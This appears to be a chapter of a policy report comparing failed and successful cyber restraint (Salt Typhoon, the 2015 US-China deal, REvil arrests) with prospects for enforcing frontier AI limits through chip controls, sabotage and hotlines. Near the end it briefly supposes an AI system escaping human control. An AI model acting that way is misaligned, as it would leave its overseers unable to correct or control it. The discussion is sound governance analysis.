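Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that came to light in 2024, tested how much the United States would give up to punish an intrusion. The hackers broke into at least nine American phone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). They also reached the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

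Known victims later numbered in the hundreds, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). At T-Mobile, which suffered relatively little harm, the security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable to the machine the hackers were using. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from several governments, says the hackers often altered routers to keep long-term access. It lists Australia, Canada and New Zealand among the other countries where investigators had seen them.

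Despite its scale, the campaign probably broke no UN norm. The hackers copied information, and there is no public evidence that they damaged anything. Western agencies have carried out similar operations. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that British intelligence had hacked Belgacom, Belgium's largest phone company.

The first American penalties were light. On 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025) announced sanctions on one Chinese firm, Sichuan Juxinhe. In August the NSA named two more companies that supplied China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces. An article in Lawfare urged the Treasury to sanction those two.

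The US government had planned to sanction the ministry itself, which would have been a much stronger step. It dropped the plan to protect a trade truce that Washington and Beijing had agreed by late 2025, according to a Financial Times story summarised in NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) points out that no other adversary has as much economic leverage over the United States. Before a planned 2026 meeting between the two presidents, the administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment for data centres, The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports. Britain did sanction two Chinese firms, which Telco Magazine's *UK Sanctions Salt Typhoon Hackers Tied to Telco Breaches* (2026) links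 to the campaign.

American defences were also slow to improve. In June 2022 a report for CISA, the cybersecurity agency, found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks, and CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden believes that earlier publication would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks. He may be overstating the case, since two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through the best-known of these weaknesses.

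In August 2026 a congressional committee found that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and private links in American data centres, years after losing or failing to get their licences. Regulators had never ordered them to remove the hardware. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) adds that China Mobile's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to the hackers' servers. The committee said this evidence was not definitive and did not accuse the carrier's American staff of taking part. Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) reject the findings.

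In this case the United States detected the intrusion and identified the state behind it, but decided that trade mattered more than punishing that state. It is less clear how much the United States would have done if trade had not been at stake, because American officials also regard spying as something all states do.

### What punishment has amounted to

Victims answered only 89 of the 272 operations in the Cato Institute's data with a cyber operation of their own within a year. About 60% of those responses were mild, such as defacing a website. Governments can also impose legal and diplomatic penalties, but they do so sparingly.

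| Penalty | Examples | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American indictments | 5 Chinese officers in 2014, 12 Russian officers in July 2018, 6 in October 2020, 12 Chinese hackers and officials in March 2025 | Nearly all the accused stayed out of reach |
| EU cyber sanctions | 8 people and 4 organisations by the end of 2020; 19 people and 7 organisations by March 2026 | Asset freezes and travel bans |
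| American sanctions on Chinese hacking | In January 2025, 2 companies and 1 hacker | The plan to sanction the ministry stalled |
| Expulsions | 35 Russian officials from the United States in 2016, 10 in 2021 | Russia expelled Americans in return |
| Counter-operations | The Russian propaganda company in 2018, Trickbot in 2020 | Trickbot returned within two months |

The EU had put 26 names on its cyber sanctions list in almost six years, while EuRepoC counted 179 incidents against EU members in 2025 alone. Criminals carried out many of those incidents, and one listed person or group can be responsible for many operations, but the gap is still large. The U.S. Department of the Treasury describes its own sanctions as part of a series against hackers in China. The targets have mostly been contractors and individuals, whom a spy agency can replace.

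These penalties have some effect on the people and companies they target. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese contractor whom the United States had charged with hacking, when he arrived in Milan. Sanctions can also cost a company its foreign customers. There is much less evidence that these penalties change what governments do. Fischerkeller considers shaming, indictments and sanctions failures. Healey and Snyder point to one apparent success, the fall in Chinese commercial theft around 2015, which they credit to sustained political pressure.

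Governments also don't reserve their harshest penalties for the most dangerous conduct. Laura Brent, of the Center for a New American Security, compares SolarWinds with the Chinese attack on Microsoft's email servers in 2021. Russia used only a small part of the access it had gained through SolarWinds. China broke into every server it could and left many of them open to other hackers. Yet the United States punished Russia more, so a hacking agency would not learn from these cases to be careful.

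### Small breaches in AI

The nearest equivalent in AI is chip smuggling. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China, and smugglers have used shell companies and resellers in other countries to get around the rules. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips, so the middle estimate would be enough for four such runs at once, if the chips were fast enough and in the right places. Even the lowest estimate would be enough for one run spread over a year.

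Later criminal cases suggest that the trade is large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The accused allegedly set up dummy servers to fool auditors. If this is true, inspectors trying to verify an AI agreement by counting chips would also need to check that the machines are real.

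American policy has also wavered. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a smuggling network that dealt in at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

Copying a model's answers is harder to stop than smuggling. This practice, called distillation, involves training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer could easily produce, so individual accounts would not necessarily have looked suspicious. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax held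 more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek only about 150,000. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress the same month.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies and want tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot check the account records.

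Laboratories have also lost secrets to employees and hackers. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them while working on a start-up in China. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the police, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

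AI companies break or weaken their own promises too. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI, but Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, but Google said it was honouring its commitments. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework, and METR found published frameworks from twelve by the end of 2025.

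Anthropic's case is closest to the cyber pattern. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both companies changed their rules openly rather than cheating, but the effect on other companies may be much the same, because each retreat gives them less reason to hold back.

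| Conduct | Rule it breaks | Have states agreed to the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | American export law | No, and China objects to the controls |
| Copying a model's outputs | The AI company's terms of use; courts have barely tested whether it is also illegal | No |
| Theft of secrets | Criminal law in the United States and many other countries | Partly: in 2015 the G20 rejected state-backed hacking that steals secrets for commercial gain |
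| Weakening a safety promise | Often nothing; sometimes a summit pledge | Governments have welcomed such pledges, but companies made them |

Since January 2026, California has also been able to fine a large developer that ignores its published safety framework. The developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

No government has promised to limit its frontier AI development, so none of this conduct breaks such a promise. A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips is evading a rule that its rival imposed on it, and it might behave differently under a rule that its own government had accepted and wanted to keep. The smuggling is better evidence about enforcement, because it shows that even the United States, with strong laws and influence over most of the supply chain, can lose track of tens of thousands of chips a year.

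### Taking away chips or customers

If a state broke an AI agreement, the United States and its partners could punish it by cutting off its supply of chips. This would hurt more than most penalties for hacking, because only a few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, even without an agreement, so it has less left to withhold as punishment. An agreement that gave China more chips in return for limits on training would restore the threat, since China would have a supply to lose, but it would also give China more hardware it could use to break those limits.

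China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons, and the trade truce followed. The same truce stopped the sanctions over Salt Typhoon. A chip embargo over a doubtful or minor breach, such as a training run slightly over the limit, could set off another trade war, and officials would have to decide whether the breach justified that risk.

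Governments have more power over companies, which depend on them for permission to operate and sell, but some of the penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law, while training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions. The EU can fine providers of such models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is enough to matter. It could also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, but the developer could continue to train it elsewhere.

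### Deterrence by sabotage

All these penalties come after a breach, which is too late if the breach can produce a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will instead stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI when the paper came out.

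Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has good reason to interfere when a rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it loses control, so either outcome threatens the state's survival. Interference is also feasible, because AI projects need large data centres that are hard to protect. A state could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage of training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Since each state knows that the others would do this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it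 already describes the situation of the great powers.

In the worked model of restraint, sabotage differs from ordinary punishment because it lowers *w*, the chance that a breach wins outright. With a prize of 50 and a monitor that catches nine breaches in ten, restraint failed once a government put its chance of winning above about 14%. To restore restraint, sabotage has to stop about a third of secret programmes if that chance is 20% without interference, and almost three quarters if it is 50%. Sabotage has an advantage over sanctions because it doesn't require persuading the other government. Hacking has a poor record of winning concessions, but delaying a secret programme may be enough.

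It is less clear that sabotage would delay a project for long. Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Developers save copies of a model throughout a training run, so they might lose only a few hours of work if an attack crashed the computers. To cause a longer delay, a saboteur would have to destroy equipment or corrupt the model subtly enough that nobody noticed for weeks. Nuclear retaliation deters because both sides are sure it would work, but Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could rely on sabotage or know when to attempt it.

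Enforcing AI restraint by cyberattack would also bring in the problems that weaken restraint in cyberspace. To be ready to sabotage a data centre, a state has to break into it or its power supply well in advance. An owner who discovers the intrusion can't tell whether its purpose is to watch a training run, steal the model, stop a forbidden project or prepare for war. If the target is a power plant that also serves a city, attacking it looks very much like the conduct that norm 13(f) discourages. The state would then be breaking the cyber norms to enforce an AI norm, and its rivals could describe any intrusion into a power grid as a precaution against superintelligence.

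Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning. Engineers might blame a failed training run on a software bug, and the developer would then learn nothing about what its rival won't tolerate. They might also suspect sabotage when there was none, or blame the wrong country. The saboteur could explain what it had done and why, but that would reveal how it got in, and it would lose its access.

The threshold is vague as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to aggressive bids for dominance, a phrase a government could apply to almost any large training run by a rival. If states answered every ambitious project with minor sabotage, the result would resemble persistent engagement. Each side would treat constant interference as normal and could not tell a warning from routine harassment. But states that waited until a project was unmistakably dangerous might act too late. Jason Ross Arnold warns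 in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a breakthrough that needed little extra hardware, or attack a harmless project. False alarms already make an agreement less worth keeping, and here one could lead a state to attack another country's infrastructure.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this. They want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking out of mistaken fear. These measures would help, but they require much of the same cooperation and monitoring as an ordinary agreement. An open missile strike on a remote data centre would leave little doubt about who was responsible or what they objected to. It would also be an armed attack, and the target country could lawfully respond with force.

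## Cases in which cyber restraint held, and why

States have held back in cyberspace a few times, at least for a while. If the four causes explain why restraint usually fails, breaches in these cases should have been easier to see, trace, define or punish. The best-documented case is a promise not to steal business secrets.

### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), intellectual property included trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to help with each other's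 investigations, hold high-level talks on cybercrime twice a year, and set up a hotline.

The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi was deliberately narrow. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) points out that it left most espionage alone, because the United States wanted to keep spying. The theft of American personnel files discovered in 2015 would not have broken it. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that the American government does not spy for commercial gain. By its own account, then, the United States gave up nothing, while China gave up something useful, mostly in return for relief from a threat.

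That threat had grown slowly. Brookings' *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China?* describes years of private complaints, public ones in 2013, and the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014, after which China suspended bilateral talks on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the assets of foreign hackers. Hackett's *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage* (2015) reported that by the end of August the administration was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. Xi sent his domestic security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks that ended with an all-night meeting. Hackett's *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (2015) reported that officials then shelved the sanctions to avoid spoiling Xi's visit. Obama kept sanctions as an option and asked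 at the news conference whether actions would follow words.

Hacking by suspected Chinese groups did fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the firm believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It draws on FireEye's investigations and its monitoring of customers' networks, and counts 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

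The monthly figures show break-ins active in a given month, so an intruder who stayed for half a year presumably counts six times. Otherwise a single month with 70 would be hard to reconcile with a total of 262 over 40 months. Part of the fall could therefore reflect shorter stays. The figures for the last few months are also probably too low. Mandiant estimated that the typical intruder in 2015 went unnoticed for 146 days, so many break-ins from spring 2016 would still have been undiscovered when the report came out that June. The blog emptywheel raised this problem at the time, but delayed discovery can't explain a decline that had already lasted two years.

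The larger difficulty is that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further dip before Xi's visit, but concluded that the agreement was only one of many changes. Xi was cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, probably including officers who hacked on the side. He was also bringing the military's hackers under central control. According to The Strategist, Chinese military intelligence had often served state companies. In 2012, for example, the oil company CNOOC asked it for information on American firms to help in negotiations. A reorganisation in December 2015 put most military hackers into a new force that concentrated on preparing for war, which came too late to start the decline but could have prolonged it. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* mentions a more provocative theory that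 purely commercial spying was never a priority for the central government, which would mean Xi gave up very little.

The decline began before the agreement but just after the first American indictments, in May 2014. This timing is evidence against the agreement as the cause, but not against American pressure. The indictments may have caused some of the decline that people later credited to the agreement, but too many things changed at once to tell from this one case.

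Some of the hacking may have shifted to other countries rather than stopped. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, cites Kaspersky's finding that Chinese attacks on Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. More hopefully, Segal also notes that Britain and the G20 obtained similar promises from China within two months of the U.S. deal, and that the hotline was working by August 2016.

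By 2018 the restraint had weakened. An Australian institute's study, summarised by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that China was breaking, or probably breaking, its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany. Much of the hacking had passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose attacks were more selective. The ministry had been part of the Chinese side in the new dialogue from the start, as War on the Rocks noted in 2015. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers associated with the ministry over a campaign that had continued into that year. Britain said the campaign broke China's promises to London and the G20 (The Jakarta Post, *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*, 2018). A month earlier Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had also accused China of breaking the agreement, but added that there were far fewer attacks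 than before 2015.

The agreement worked around some of the four causes without removing them. Chinese hackers remained hard to see, but private security firms were watching thousands of company networks. Mandiant's 2013 report and the indictments made denial less plausible. The United States also countered salami tactics by threatening to punish the whole campaign at once, so no single theft had to justify sanctions.

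The agreement dealt least well with defining a breach, because the definition depended on the thief's purpose. FireEye saw hackers collect files on navigation technology, which could help an army or a company, but it could not tell which purpose the theft served without knowing where the files went. The same problem applies to AI. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) reports that former officials warned Congress in July 2026 that China would use many methods to steal technology from American AI companies, both for its economy and for its armed forces. If China stole a frontier model, it could claim a national security purpose, which the 2015 promise doesn't cover.

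### Sixteen sectors and the REvil arrests

In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide forced Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, to shut down for several days. Later that month another gang, REvil, hit the meat company JBS, which paid an $11 million ransom. American officials believed that both gangs had members in Russia. Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of sixteen sectors that Biden said should be off limits to attack. He warned that the United States would respond if Russia violated those limits.

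Putin did not publicly accept the list, which was also much broader than Xi's promise. The American government's sixteen critical sectors include energy, water and hospitals, but also food, information technology and "commercial facilities", which covers hotels and shopping centres. About two weeks after the summit, REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and through it up to 1,500 businesses. The FBI began counting ransomware attacks on critical sectors that June, and by the end of the year it had received 649 reports from fourteen of the sixteen sectors. These attacks were mostly crimes rather than state operations, so they show more about how little the list deterred hackers than about what the Russian government was doing.

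Then, on 14 January 2022, Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses at the request of the United States, detained fourteen members of REvil, and seized cash and twenty expensive cars. An American official said that one of those detained was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. It was the clearest case yet of a government following norm 13(c) by stopping hackers on its own territory after another state complained.

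Cooperation ended soon after it produced a result. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and in April a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the cybersecurity channel. Russian courts eventually sentenced eight of the accused and freed four of them at once because they had already served their time.

The timing of Russia's arrests of REvil members makes them hard to interpret. Russian troops were already massing around Ukraine, and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites on the day of the raids. Moscow may have been offering a favour that it could withdraw. It also gave up little by making the arrests, because a multinational police and military operation had already forced REvil offline in October 2021.

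Still, the raids show that Russia could find these people when it wanted to. Observability and attribution were not obstacles, at least for the Russian authorities, and the threshold was no more settled than before. The difference was that the Kremlin placed more value on its relations with Washington in January, a change that reversed in February.

### The ceiling on escalation

The most durable restraint, which nobody negotiated, is that state hackers have rarely if ever killed anyone directly, though they have caused billions of dollars of damage. The deaths that investigators have linked to hacking mostly involve criminals and hospitals. In 2025, for example, a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing laboratory had contributed to a patient's death.

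No government appears to have responded to a cyber operation alone as it would to an armed attack. After Iran's cyberattack in 2022, Albania's prime minister considered asking NATO for collective defence but decided against it. Governments have also used hacking to avoid a war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers instead.

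One explanation is that people put hacking in a different category from bombing, even when it does the same harm. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019) tested this by giving members of the American public scenarios in which an enemy attacked the United States, varying at random whether the enemy used a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the attacks were of comparable size. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading.

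Public surveys are limited evidence of restraint because the public does not decide on retaliation, and people may react differently to a real blackout than they do in a survey. But Schneider found similar caution among experienced officials and officers in war games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. The players mostly held back their own cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun, and often did little in response to cyberattacks against them.

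In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), the political scientists Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that governments avoid escalating in cyberspace mainly because it is hard to do. A government that wants to retaliate may have no access to a suitable target, because hackers can need months to get into a network. Even with access, the effects of an attack are uncertain and usually limited, and the government may lose its access by using it. It could respond with bombs instead, but few cyberattacks do enough harm to make that worthwhile.

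Russia's conduct in Ukraine supports Borghard and Lonergan's argument. From October 2022 it attacked the Ukrainian power grid with missiles and drones, causing far longer and wider blackouts than its hackers had caused in 2015 and 2016. Sandworm did cut power in one place that October, but the effect was minor compared with that of the missiles. If Russia had been sparing power grids out of restraint, it would not have bombed them. It seems to have relied on missiles because they worked better.

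The firebreak could still matter between states that are not at war, and the two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If hackers stay below the ceiling because their tools are weak, AI systems that find access faster and cause more reliable damage could lead them to exceed it. If they stay below it because people think of hacking as something less than war, the ceiling might hold for longer. Neither explanation gives much reason to hope for a cap on frontier AI. States tolerate limits on hacking that has little military use, but they want frontier AI because they expect it to be very powerful.

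### Whether states want restraint at all

The Russian arrests fit the rival explanation better than any of the four causes. According to this explanation, governments hack because it benefits them, and they would continue even if every operation were visible. Hacking gives them intelligence and access to networks they could use in a future war, and it has given China technology and North Korea money. The penalty is usually an indictment or a few sanctions. The norms are loose because the states that wrote them wanted to keep their most useful operations, including espionage and pre-positioning.

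Poor evidence was probably not the main obstacle to restraint. Governments became much quicker to name culprits after 2015, but state hacking did not become rarer. The US government knew who was behind Salt Typhoon and still put trade first. Chinese commercial theft fell when the United States made the consequences more serious, without any inspectors or new technical means of verification.

Borghard and Lonergan's *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018) adds reasons why a government might refuse a deal even if it wanted less hacking overall. States can't measure one another's strength in cyberspace, aren't sure what a given cyber weapon would do, and can't easily monitor or enforce compliance. Better detection of breaches would help only with monitoring and enforcement. A government still wouldn't know whether it was ahead, so it couldn't tell whether a limit would help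 or hurt it, and the two sides would ruin their arsenals if they revealed them to find out.

James Lewis also puts interest before verification in the case of AI. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that the parties must first share a perception of the risk. The Cuban missile crisis gave Soviet and American leaders that perception, and many of them also remembered the Second World War. The parties must then agree that the risk requires action. Lewis thinks this agreement is missing today, because China worries about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the danger without a pause. He also thinks the talks should involve few states, since each extra participant makes agreement harder, and that they need the support of the leaders of the major nuclear powers. Even if China were willing to negotiate, it might do so mainly to slow the United States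 down. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

Whether a government wants mutual restraint depends partly on whether it can check that its rival is complying. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 1 to a state, mutual hacking is worth 0, and holding back while the rival secretly hacks is worth −2. If the state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will cheat, joining an agreement is worth −0.5 on average, and it will refuse. If better monitoring cuts that chance to 20%, joining is worth 0.4, and it will agree. Before the monitoring improved, the state would have seemed to outsiders not to want restraint, although it refused only because the risk of being the only one to hold back was too high.

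The nuclear test ban shows how fear and monitoring can work together. The Soviet Union and the United States had been discussing a ban since the 1950s, and they signed one within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis had frightened their leaders, while seismographs had not suddenly improved. But the treaty's scope depended on monitoring. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) explains that it banned only the kinds of test that American leaders believed they could verify. Better seismographs and exchanges of data later made underground tests much easier to detect, and a 1996 treaty banned those too, although it has never entered into force. On this account, nuclear arms control took decades to build, and in 1945 it looked about as hopeless as cyber arms control does now.

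This reply works only for states that would value mutual restraint if they could trust it. Major powers probably see espionage as a game of Deadlock, in which each side prefers mutual spying to mutual restraint. They have spied on one another for centuries and show no wish to stop. They may feel differently about peacetime attacks on power grids and hospitals, where most of them have more to lose than to gain. The rival explanation is therefore strongest for espionage, the most common kind of hacking, and the four causes matter more for attacks on critical infrastructure, which norm 13(f) was meant to stop.

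AI is harder to classify. Governments know from long experience what they gain from espionage, but none has seen an AI escape control or a country gain a decisive lead in AI. Their interest in restraint therefore depends on forecasts, and a serious accident could change it quickly. If they then sought an agreement, they would have to rely on whatever monitoring was ready, as the parties to the 1963 test ban did.

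### What the exceptions had in common

| | Commercial theft, 2015 | Sixteen sectors, 2021 | Ceiling on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two | Two | All states |
| Line | Narrow, but dependent on the thief's purpose | Broad | Clear at the top: killing and large-scale destruction |
| Cost of crossing it | Sanctions on Chinese companies | An American response | Military retaliation |
| Leaders' attention | Both presidents announced the promise | Both presidents discussed the list | Mainly in crises |
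| How long it held | Two or three years | Russia's cooperation ended after eight months | Since state hacking began |

The two negotiated cases both had few parties, a threatened penalty and the personal attention of presidents. The one with the narrower prohibition worked better. In *Three Measures That Could Pave the Way to Building Successful Cyber Norms*, Eggenschwiler and Silomon recommend narrow norms, such as one for financial infrastructure, because a specific rule leaves less room to argue about instruments, targets and effects. This pattern is weak evidence of what made restraint hold, because there are only two negotiated cases and much else was happening in both.

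American and Chinese talks on AI involve few parties and have some attention from the two leaders. But the governments have not yet agreed on a narrow prohibition, since they have not even defined the incidents they are supposed to report to each other. There is also no credible threat of punishment. In 2015 the United States threatened China with sanctions it had never used before. Now the United States withholds its best chips, and China has shown with rare earths that it can retaliate, so a new threat would be weaker and riskier to carry out.

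A cap on frontier AI would also require a different kind of sacrifice. Obama gave up a practice that his government already denied, Xi gave up one use of hacking but kept his hackers, and Putin gave up some criminals. Under a cap, Washington and Beijing would have to forgo, for years, a capability that each considers central to its future. The restraint that Washington obtained from Beijing and Moscow lasted only as long as they valued good relations more than the hacking.

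## Voluntary commitments and hotlines, from cyberspace to AI

Governments and AI companies have so far agreed to hold talks, warn one another about serious incidents and hire safety auditors, which is much less than a cap on frontier AI. Rival states have been given no way to check that these promises are kept. Most of the promises work like confidence-building measures, which states have also used in cyberspace for more than ten years.

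### What a promise can do without verification

During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline between Washington and Moscow to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Kosygin could check Johnson's claim because Soviet ships in the area could watch the aircraft.

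A warning also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway told the Russian government that it was about to launch a research rocket, but nobody passed the notice on to the radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea.

An unverified promise can help the parties warn each other and avoid misunderstandings. It can also set out what they expect of one another, as the eleven UN norms do.

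None of this makes a secret breach easier to find. In the worked model of restraint, a hotline lowers *q*, the chance of a false alarm. If it halves *q* from 10% to 5%, then with the weakest detection in the model's table (*D* = 0.15), restraint holds against a temptation of up to 0.88 instead of 0.64. Raising *D* to 0.21 would do as much. But if *D* is zero, a hotline deters nothing, because false alarms matter only when they can undermine a working threat.

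The message must also be believable. Innocent and guilty states will both deny an accusation, so the accuser learns nothing from a bare denial. It helps more to send something a guilty state would struggle to produce, such as server logs or an offer to let investigators examine the machines.

### Hotlines and contact lists in cyberspace

In June 2013, at a G8 summit in Northern Ireland, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three communication links for dealing with cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical data about malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that had exchanged notices about missiles since 1988, would also relay urgent questions about hacking. The White House cybersecurity coordinator would have a direct telephone line to a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

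On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, American officials used the link between the nuclear centres to complain to Russia about hacking, reportedly for the first time. Russian military intelligence had stolen emails from the Democratic Party, WikiLeaks was publishing them, and American agencies had publicly blamed Russia more than three weeks earlier. NBC News reported in December that the officials had told Russia that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace, and that the United States would hold Russia to it. American officials described Russia's reply as noncommittal.

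WikiLeaks kept publishing the stolen emails until the election. Officials saw no attack on the vote count, the attack they had feared most, but the hotline cannot be confidently credited with preventing one, because Obama had already warned Putin in person in September and it is unclear whether Russia had planned such an attack. The hotline delivered a clear threat in private, but it could not serve its main purpose of clearing up misunderstandings, because Russia knew what it was doing.

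A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

The UN directory of contact points is meant for more ordinary emergencies. If an attack on a hospital network comes from servers in another country, the hospital's government can look up whom to call there. States agreed on the directory's details in 2023, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, opened it in May 2024. Each government can name a diplomat and a technical expert as its contacts, and UNODA sends them test messages to see whether they reply. More than a hundred states had joined by 2025.

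In 2021, UN experts had removed one reason for not answering such a notice by stating that acknowledging it does not mean accepting what it says. States do not publish the messages they send through the directory, so outsiders can't tell how much it has helped.

A hotline probably helps most when both governments want the attack to stop. Russia and Ukraine both belonged to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe when it adopted cyber confidence-building measures, including a list of contacts, in December 2013. Two years later, Russian hackers cut off power in western Ukraine.

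### The American–Chinese dialogue on AI

The United States proposed a similar arrangement for AI shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

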